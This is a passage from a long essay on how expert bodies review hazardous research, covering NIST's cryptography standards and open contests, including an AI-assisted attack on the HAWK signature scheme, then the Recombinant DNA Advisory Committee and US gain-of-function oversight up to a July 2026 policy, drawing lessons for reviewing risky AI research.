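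NIST asked its outside advisory committee to examine how it wrote standards, and the committee recruited seven experts, including Rivest, whose grant proposal the NSA had tried to stop in 1980. The July 2014 review advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, to document its decisions, and to consult the NSA only if it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when warranted. On this view, NIST's independence depended on its expertise, because a body that cannot check what its most knowledgeable adviser tells it will follow that adviser, whatever its charter says.

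NIST dropped Dual_EC from the final revision of the standard in 2015. The next year it adopted written principles for developing cryptographic standards, including transparency, openness and technical merit, and promised to be more open about the NSA's contributions. But in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records of the NSA's role in its newest standards.

### Open competitions and the HAWK attack

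NIST already had a method that cryptographers trusted more. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to propose a replacement for the ageing encryption standard. It has since run similar contests for hash functions and for codes that a quantum computer could not break. The designers publish a full specification and explain their choices. Other cryptographers, including rival contestants, try to break the entries and publish what they find. NIST narrows the field over several rounds, gives its reasons in public reports, and makes the final choice.

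The first contest accepted fifteen entries and in 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians. Rijndael had also been the clear favourite in a poll of cryptographers at the last conference. NIST standardized both Rijndael and Dual_EC within five years of each other, but few cryptographers lost confidence in Rijndael after 2013. They did not have to trust NIST's motives, because the designers were independent of the agency and hundreds of people had tried to break the cipher.

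Contestants accept rulings they dislike for much the same reason, since they can check a published attack for themselves. In 2022 researchers broke two candidate schemes, neither of which became a standard. Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist among the quantum-resistant signature schemes, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that had just advanced to a further round, in about an hour on a single processor core.

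A more recent test involved HAWK, a candidate in NIST's contest for further quantum-resistant signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so halving it would reduce the steps needed to break a scheme from 2^128 to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

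The contest worked, in that the flaw emerged before anyone had deployed the scheme and the designers accepted it at once. But a candidate's survival is only as reassuring as the effort that went into attacking it, and a model found in less than three days of work a flaw that two years of human effort had missed. NIST's other candidates need similar testing by models before their survival is strong evidence that they are secure.

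A committee reviewing hazardous papers can borrow only part of this approach. Cryptographers can publish an attack on HAWK because HAWK protects nothing yet, and publication lets everyone confirm that the decision to drop it was right. If a committee refuses a paper because it contains a dangerous method, the author's colleagues cannot see the method, which is the evidence for the refusal. Like the cryptographers who received objections from the NSA in 1980, they have to judge the ruling by who made it.

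## The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In 1974 molecular biologists who were worried about recombinant DNA proposed limits on their own experiments before any agency had asked for them. The technique splices a gene from one species into the DNA of another, usually a bacterium that copies the gene whenever it divides. Their proposal led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The committee had an advantage over the NSA's scheme for cryptography because it could argue in public, which let researchers see the reasons for its decisions. It could do so because the danger came from organisms that might escape from a laboratory, and describing an experiment did little harm.

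### The moratorium and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague who worked on such viruses phoned to object. Berg consulted others and postponed that part of the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) follows the dispute from that call. Fredrickson is well informed but not neutral, since he became director of NIH in 1975 and issued its rules for recombinant DNA research.

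By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first was giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and the second was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique. Unlike Szilard, who had asked better-placed physicists to give up publishing, the signatories were leaders of their field and were giving up experiments they might have done themselves. Roy Curtiss,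 a microbiologist in Alabama, answered with a sixteen-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop work he had already begun.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg chose the participants, most of whom were molecular biologists, and few knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause one. They admitted that they had too little experience. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about liability and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the rules themselves.

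The organizers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a vote just before lunch on the last day. Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues proposed in the published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, with greater protection at first and changes as knowledge improved. They admitted that the first estimates of risk would be intuitive. They wanted scientists to defer a few experiments, including copying toxin genes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

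### How review worked

The NIH committee met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. It then spent most of 1975 writing its own guidelines. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented, and issued the guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes two scales of containment.

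Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was much like a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and in P3 air flowed inward throughout the laboratory. In P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment, which Sydney Brenner had championed at Asilomar, ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the higher levels, scientists weakened K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They had to send NIH data showing that the weakened strain actually died.

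Each type of experiment had a required level on both scales. DNA from monkeys, for example, might contain hidden viruses able to infect people, so the Asilomar statement recommended copying it only in a weakened host and in a laboratory with moderate containment. Researchers could look up the requirements for most experiments without waiting for a committee to debate them. A more thoroughly weakened bacterium could justify a less elaborate laboratory.

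Each university also had an institutional biosafety committee to oversee its own laboratories. American scientists at first opposed giving these local committees much power. Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they did not want colleagues down the hall second-guessing their experiments and were used to NIH panels judging their grant proposals. But NIH then had to approve every change to a project already under way, and the delays irritated the scientists. Later revisions to the guidelines gave most decisions to the local committees. The contents list of NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) shows that by then only the top class of experiment needed local committee approval, national committee review and NIH approval before it could begin.

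The national committee only advised NIH, which made the decisions and enforced them through its grants. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost all his federal research funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's ethics board had rejected the plan. The NIH guidelines apply to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives NIH money for some of it, so one scientist's violation can concern the whole university. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that federal policies of this kind, including the later ones on dangerous pathogens, generally do not cover privately funded research.

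Companies could submit their work voluntarily. In 1980 NIH added a section to the guidelines that let them register experiments and have NIH check the membership of their biosafety committees. NIH also promised to protect their commercial secrets. By the time Talbot wrote, 51 companies had registered committees. Several also asked permission to exceed the ten-litre limit to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and NIH agreed after the advisory committee studied their proposals.

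This is a better record of voluntary submission than the NSA's, but companies had reasons to cooperate besides trust. Members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several cities had passed their own rules, and a company selling injected insulin could benefit from a federal committee's approval. Fredrickson conceded that NIH had limited ability to protect the companies' secrets. It is also unclear how many companies never registered.

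### Who should sit

In 1976 Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and asked for a review board. It later extended the moratorium for three more months.

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a panel of biologists because he thought it would be extremely hard to find any without preconceived views. Combe had said much the same of the anatomists. Sullivan also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He appointed nine residents instead. Cramer's *Sullivan Names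 Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists them with their occupations. They included a former mayor who was in business, a structural engineer, a nurse and social worker, a hospital board secretary and a professor of urban policy.

The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed the next month. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the final vote was unanimous. Even Vellucci voted in favor after his proposal for a complete ban failed. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went beyond NIH by requiring safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' committees. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about the research, but both praised the board in The Harvard Crimson.

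Talbot writes that none of the citizens' board members knew anything about recombinant DNA when they were appointed. One, however, was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists who wrote the national rules had especially lacked advice from such specialists, who would have known how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

The national committee changed more slowly. It began with 14 members, all scientists, and at its own suggestion added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. In December 1978 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, enlarged it to 25 voting members and took the power to appoint them away from NIH's director. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that 14 new members joined that month, six of them non-biologists.

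| Body | Voting members | Seats for outsiders | Who appointed them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH committee, at first | 14 | None | NIH director |
| NIH committee, 1976 | 16 | 2 | NIH director |
| Cambridge board, 1976 | 9 | All 9 | City manager |
| NIH committee, from December 1978 | 25 | At least 6, for knowledge of law, ethics, public attitudes, the environment or health | Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare |

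Fifteen federal agencies eventually had non-voting seats on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Each university's own committee had to include at least two people from outside the university to represent the surrounding community.

According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested against the enlargement because they feared that laymen would not understand the science. Their worry was reasonable, but the committee's later rulings do not support it, since the enlarged committee loosened the rules faster than the scientists had on their own.

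### Relaxing the rules

The guidelines hardly changed for two and a half years after June 1976, although NIH officials could see within six months that they needed revision. The guidelines included no procedure for revising them. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, removed the main scientific obstacle to revision when they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. One of the Asilomar panels had discussed much of this in its report, but the Asilomar meeting moved too fast for the participants to absorb it.

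The 1978 revision finally supplied a procedure. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least thirty days before a meeting, the committee debated it in public alongside the written comments, and NIH then published its decision. It went on to change the rules about every three months. The main steps were these:

- In December 1978 NIH lowered containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous.
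- In January 1980 it lowered physical containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used. Many researchers now had to notify only their local committee.
- In November 1980 it lowered containment again and reduced the paperwork.
- In July 1981 it exempted K-12 experiments and those with a few other hosts, after representatives of local committees had written to ask for a change.

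The evidence for these steps was good but not complete. Talbot points out that after ten years and millions of recombinant organisms, nobody had demonstrated a hazard. But most of those organisms had been in some form of containment, so this record could not prove that containment was unnecessary. The stronger evidence came from studies of the organisms themselves, some of which NIH paid for. Opponents sued to block one of these risk experiments, and a court ruled against them in March 1978.

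Nobody seems to have measured whether relaxing the rules made researchers trust the committee. The procedure did give them a reason to tell the committee the truth, because data showing that an experiment was safe could free them from a rule. It also showed that a strict rule accepted in 1976 did not have to be permanent. But the years from 1976 to 1978 are a better test of trust than the relaxation that followed, because researchers then worked under rules that many thought excessive. Even that test is imperfect, since researchers who broke the rules stood to lose their grants.

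Biologists started with strict rules and then found that the hazard was smaller than they had feared. AI researchers may not be able to count on the same outcome, because a committee for AI may have to tighten its rules as models improve. It will then need researchers' trust most when it adds restrictions to their work.

### Did scientists keep control?

On the third day at Asilomar, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that included working molecular biologists. The group argued that the profession could not wisely regulate the technique alone and that the public should take part in the decision. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Critics have since argued that the scientists defined the problem as one of laboratory safety because that was a problem only they could solve. Questions about who should decide, or whether anyone should alter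 human genes at all, would have required other participants.

The committee had little independence from NIH, which paid for most of the research, chose the first reviewers and made the final decisions. Paul Berg chose the participants for the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and David Baltimore opened it by telling them that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. The organizers had left gene therapy and biological weapons off the agenda. In June 1982 the committee also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA in biological weapons, reasoning that an existing treaty already covered it.

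The critics' case is weaker if they mean that scientists played down the risks. The first rules were too strict, and the scientists who wrote them suffered most as a result. In 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The committee published a version of their plan for comment, then voted 17 to 3 for a rival proposal by Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Only six seats were reserved for outsiders, so most of the scientists who voted must have chosen to keep the penalties. Some may have done so out of self-interest, since federal rules helped keep Congress and city councils from writing their own.

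Defenders of Asilomar reply that only experts could have made the rules workable, and biological containment supports their case. Scientists at the meeting designed a gene-carrying virus that would be less able to survive outside the laboratory, an idea that a panel of lawyers and citizens is unlikely to have had. But the experts in splicing genes were not experts in epidemics, and as a result researchers worked under needless restrictions for more than two years. The Cambridge board suggests how to divide the work. It accepted most of the experts' rules but decided for itself whether they were good enough for the city. A biologist accused of self-dealing could point to the board's nine residents, who had nothing to gain from the research.

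### Gene therapy and the end of case review

By 1982 the committee was running short of work. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how it took on more in 1983, when it agreed to help NIH respond to *Splicing Life*, a report that had suggested the committee review plans to put DNA into human beings. Patients now bore the risk, and the committee had to judge whether an experiment was fair to them as well as whether anything might escape.

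Steven Rosenberg, a surgeon at the National Cancer Institute, was one of the first researchers to submit such a plan. He wanted to put a marker gene into patients' immune cells so that he could track them. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, Rosenberg (2021) recalls a split vote in 1988 and then a demand for a unanimous one, which he won 13 to 0. He complied with a demand well beyond a normal majority, but as a government scientist he had no other route.

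In 1995 NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, agreed to decide jointly which plans the committee should see. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval to the FDA. After receiving 71 public comments, NIH revised the plan and kept the committee as a place for public discussion.

Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after University of Pennsylvania researchers injected him with a virus carrying a corrected gene. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had earlier died of similar liver damage. NIH then asked other researchers using the same type of virus about harm to their patients. They reported 691 serious events. NIH rules required prompt reports, but the researchers had previously told NIH about only 39 of these events.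 Some may have held back reports because NIH discussed them openly, whereas the FDA kept them confidential. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust* quotes Gelsinger's father, who later wrote that people who volunteer for research want, above all, a system they can trust.

The death brought closer scrutiny for a time, but gene therapy gradually became routine. Finch and Gostin (2026) describe how the committee ended in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. Gostin had chaired an expert panel, set up at NIH's request, that advised keeping the committee only for truly novel cases. NIH adopted that rule in 2016, and local committees then referred about 1% of plans. In 2019 NIH ended case review and replaced the committee with a new panel that discussed emerging technologies without ruling on individual studies. Finch and Gostin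 report that one critic objected because local boards lost a source of specialist advice on new ethical problems.

In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. Their programme covered the use of AI in biology. It also covered biological weapons, which the organizers had left out in 1975. Three months later NIH told its new panel's members that it was closing the panel as part of a government efficiency drive. At the panel's last meeting, in September, NIH's director promised that public discussion would continue by other means but did not make clear what they were. Finch and Gostin want a permanent replacement with scientists, ethicists and lay members, and enough money to meet continuously, but they doubt that the money will come soon.

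## Review of gain-of-function research in the United States

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new trait or strengthens one it already has. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as the work around 1980 in which companies altered bacteria to make insulin. The dispute is over a small part of the field, in which virologists change a virus or another microbe so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects a new species. They want to know which changes in a natural virus should cause alarm. Critics fear that an altered virus will escape from a laboratory, or that somebody will use a published method to make one to do harm.

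The US government has changed how it reviews gain-of-function research several times since 2011, and no reviewer has kept the trust of both virologists and their critics. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could debate in public and relax its rules as evidence of safety came in. Reviewers of altered viruses have found it harder to debate in public because the details of an experiment may be dangerous to publish. They have also found it harder to relax their rules, because ten years without an accident is weak evidence about the risk of a rare accident that could kill millions.

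### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories submitted papers on NIH-funded studies of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. Each group had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

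The government referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts that NIH staff organized. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had never recommended this before, and its advice had no legal force. The editors agreed to delay publication, provided the government found a way to share the full papers with scientists and health officials who needed them. Breit had run that kind of limited circulation by post in 1940. In 2012 officials ran into export controls and freedom-of-information law, and never set up such a system.

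Many virologists regarded the request as censorship. Flu researchers did, however, announce a sixty-day halt to such experiments in January 2012. When the government issued new rules in February 2013, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt had lasted about a year to allow time for discussion. During the halt, a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full.

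NSABB met again in private on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members read the revised papers, questioned both scientists and received a classified briefing. Fouchier had by then clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, which many people had misunderstood. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. It said that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse and that the results might help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Both papers appeared within three months.

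Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH in a letter that soon leaked. He argued that the officials' choice of agenda and speakers had made this outcome likely. The board had heard from the researchers and from others with an interest in publication, but from too few disinterested experts who could challenge them. Osterholm thought officials had wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a thorough weighing of risks and benefits. NIH rejected the charge.

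The reversal alone does not show bias, since a board should be able to change its mind when it receives new data. But outsiders could not see the classified briefing or compare the two versions of the papers, and they knew that the agency that had funded the experiments had also organized the meeting. Within four months, the board had given virologists reason to think it would censor them and critics reason to think NIH could steer its decisions.

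In July 2014 NIH dismissed eleven of the board's long-serving members. It had been extending their terms, and new members were due, but the board had not met for well over a year. The dismissals also came during a new controversy over federal laboratories, which had just admitted to mishandling anthrax and bird flu samples. That October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

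### P3CO and its unnamed reviewers

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. It covered proposals that officials "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning a microbe that could spread widely and kill many people, and that someone had made more dangerous. NIH or another funding agency first decided whether a proposal fitted this description. If it did, a group of HHS officials assessed the risks and benefits and sent the agency a recommendation. According to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, the recommendation did not bind the agency.

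Very few proposals reached the group. The Hill counted three between 2017 and January 2023, all from NIH. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the total at four by July 2025. Researchers changed or dropped parts of three projects to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

The critics were more concerned about projects that never reached departmental review. During most of this period, NIH supported some 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on a separate list of dangerous microbes and toxins. Most would not have involved enhancement, so this figure is only a rough comparison for the four referrals. GAO also reports that NIH's infectious disease institute let applicants modify or remove the part of a proposal that would have triggered the departmental review. The small number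 of referrals could therefore mean that the framework discouraged risky experiments or that NIH seldom recognized them, and people outside the agency could not tell which.

Work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, made this question much more contentious. NIH had given a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2021 NIH told Congress that it had not sent the research for departmental review because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that these viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes COVID-19. NIH may have read the definition correctly, but it was deciding whether its own grant needed outside scrutiny.

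HHS did not publish the reviewers' names. In 2019 the public learned from a news report that the reviewers had cleared new bird flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka, and several scientists objected that nobody had explained the decision. Critics told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) of *The New York Times* that the evaluation was largely secret and left out work without federal funding. The secrecy did not make the system popular with virologists either. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes review as slow, opaque and restrictive for the scientists who went through it.

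Two official examinations in January 2023 reached similar conclusions. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found the policy unclear about how HHS reviewed and approved proposals. It recommended that HHS set a written standard for "reasonably anticipated" and tell the public who took part in reviews, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with these recommendations and, according to GAO, had not carried out either by December 2025. NSABB (2023), which examined the framework at the government's request, also favoured more openness about the reviewers, according to Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. It wanted the rules to cover more pathogens and to end exemptions for vaccine development and surveillance.

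Reactions to the board's draft show how hard it was to please everyone. The Center for Health Security (2023) at Johns Hopkins University praised many of the recommendations but was "seriously concerned" that some it considered among the most important were missing. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at the same centre, told Zimmer and Mueller (2023) that the draft was so vague that it might cover the kind of research behind the Ebola vaccine. She doubted that the government had the technical capacity to carry out the recommendations.

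### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House combined P3CO with its rules for other biological research that could help make weapons. The new policy seems to have come closer than any other version to satisfying both sides of the debate. Science reported that it covered more experiments than the old policy but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave it an A minus when Zimmer and Mueller (2024) asked him. He found it much clearer than the previous guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

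Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but came more than ten months late.

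Lipsitch gave the order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked, but other scientists called its wording vague and too broad. NIH then suspended 40 projects. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, notes that about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others did not use a pathogen directly but examined antibodies against deadly viruses. NIH later paused at least several more projects. A few of the projects may have deserved a closer look, but scientists had reason to think that almost any work on infectious disease could be labeled "dangerous".

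### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released eight days later, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, and that could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species or tissues it infects, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. Research that "could potentially" lead to one of them can still receive money, but only after review:

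1. Before applying for a grant, the lead investigator judges whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous and signs a declaration either way.
2. If the project may be dangerous, the investigator works with an institutional review entity on a first analysis of its risks and benefits. This is a committee at the university or company with at least five members who know the life sciences.
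3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from crossing the line.
4. The agency sends these to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government, which should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable".
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan.

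An investigator whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. Journals still largely decide what to publish, and their editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual for such papers. The policy therefore gives the new body no say over whether completed work should be published, the question NSABB faced in 2011 when two journals were waiting to print such work.

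The policy depends on investigators to declare whether their projects raise a concern. Each year, the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the declarations that report no concern, but it is not required to audit any. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment for the purposes of the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times what a false statement cost it.

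These penalties should deter someone who knowingly hides a dangerous project, even though random audits would miss at least three in four such declarations. They also put honest researchers at risk, because the policy allows punishment for failing to recognize dangerous work as well as for concealing it. For example, a laboratory might declare eight borderline projects harmless, each with a 10% chance that an auditor would disagree. If the body audits a quarter of declarations, the chance of a dispute is 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% for each project and 1 − 0.975⁸, or about 18%, for at least one of the eight. A cautious laboratory might submit every project for review, which would overload the reviewers, or move to a safer subject.

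#### Who appoints the review body

Federal funding agencies must establish the body within 90 days. Its members are to be "officials and subject matter experts" in many fields, from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The body must publish their names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. It writes its own charter, procedures and criteria.

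The policy does not specify which official picks the members, how long they serve or who can remove them, and it reserves no seats for the public. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer mark their own homework, according to 虎嗅网. That is partly right, since NIH officials will no longer carry out the main review of NIH's grants on their own. But NIH and the other agencies will jointly set up the review panel, and each agency will decide what to do with the panel's advice.

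| Reviewer | Who set it up | What it advised on | What outsiders could learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSABB, 2011–2012 | Federal government, with NIH staff running it | Publication of two papers | Members' names and the votes, but not all the evidence |
| P3CO group, from 2017 | HHS | Funding of flagged projects | Short summaries, but not the reviewers' names |
| Independent third-party review body, 2026 policy | Federal funding agencies jointly | Funding of potentially dangerous projects | Members' names and a yearly report |

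#### Research done on a computer

The funding ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. A team could use federal money to train a model that designs new viruses, and then to design one with it. The review described above would begin when somebody proposed to make the virus. For the design stage, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* adds that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently joined a call for Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Screening would also catch a dangerous design only when someone ordered the DNA to make it.

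The exemption makes sense if the main worry is that a pathogen will escape, because a computer file cannot infect anyone. It fits less well with the policy's definition of serious consequences, which includes information hazards. A good enough design for a virus is an information hazard even before anyone has made the virus. Because of the exemption, the new body will also gain little experience with the results that a committee on hazardous AI research would have to judge.

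### What virologists object to

Vague wording is the most common complaint, even among people who disagree about almost everything else. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said the "error bars" on how officials might apply the policy ran from too permissive to too restrictive. According to 虎嗅网, Gronvall said that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it.

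The policy's text supports these criticisms in places. It allows funding for potentially dangerous research if the investigator has a plan to reduce the risk, but defines such a plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potentially dangerous research. A footnote includes an instruction to weigh the possible medical benefits of research that the policy bans. The deadline for agencies to issue guidance is 180 days in one section and 120 in another.

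Some vagueness is hard to avoid. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of microbes, which are easy to apply but can omit the next threat. Nobody could have put the virus behind COVID-19 on a list in 2018. The new policy replaces lists with a judgment about risk, which its drafters tried to limit by excluding outcomes that experts would think technically possible but highly unlikely. Published decisions could make the definition clearer over time, as rulings do for other broad rules, but a virologist applying for a grant this year has no past decisions to consult.

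Virologists also object to delay. The 90-day target for review would be tolerable if it covered the whole wait, but the 90 days start only after the institution's committee has finished its work and the body has received the papers. The policy sets no penalty for missing the target. The pause has been harder on researchers than the review is likely to be. Some of the 40 suspended projects have been idle for well over a year, which is much of a young scientist's contract.

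Researchers also worry about political influence. The Executive Office of the President has final approval of every agency's plans for carrying out the policy, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies may contribute to reviews. Gronvall told Reardon she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The policy's text cannot prove that motive, but the choice of tuberculosis projects for suspension makes it easier to believe. The American Society for Microbiology was less critical. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards but said that at home the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

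These objections explain why a virologist might not be fully candid in this review, though they are not an argument against all review. Researchers who were candid about a recombinant DNA experiment could get it freed from a rule, but under the 2026 policy a researcher who admits to a doubt faces more paperwork, a delay, and perhaps a ban.

### What the critics object to

Critics mainly object that the people who judge the research have usually been the people who fund it or do it. Stanford scholars interviewed by Lab Manager noted that NIH tries both to promote research and to stop dangerous research, and that these aims sometimes conflict. They called for a new regulator, although they generally thought the country had too much regulation. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues also favoured an independent authority in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025). Of its five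 authors, Robert Kadlec had led the HHS office that coordinated P3CO reviews, and Gerald Parker had chaired NSABB when it examined them. In March 2025 members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to create an independent board whose approval would be required for federal funding of high-risk research. This would have given the board more power than any reviewer so far.

The 2026 policy meets some of this criticism. Its reviewers will be named, and they must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. But Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that experts are still asking who will choose them. The policy also leaves the first analysis of a project to the investigator and a committee at the investigator's own institution. Committee members may not have a conflict of interest with research they review, but their university has its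 own interest if it stands to receive a large grant. Unlike the recombinant DNA guidelines, the new policy only encourages institutions to include people from the community.

Some privately funded research is also exempt from mandatory reporting. An institution that takes federal funds for the life sciences must report potentially dangerous projects even when someone else pays for them. The government only strongly encourages institutions that take no federal funds to follow similar procedures, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of federal funding later. It has promised to look into new laws.

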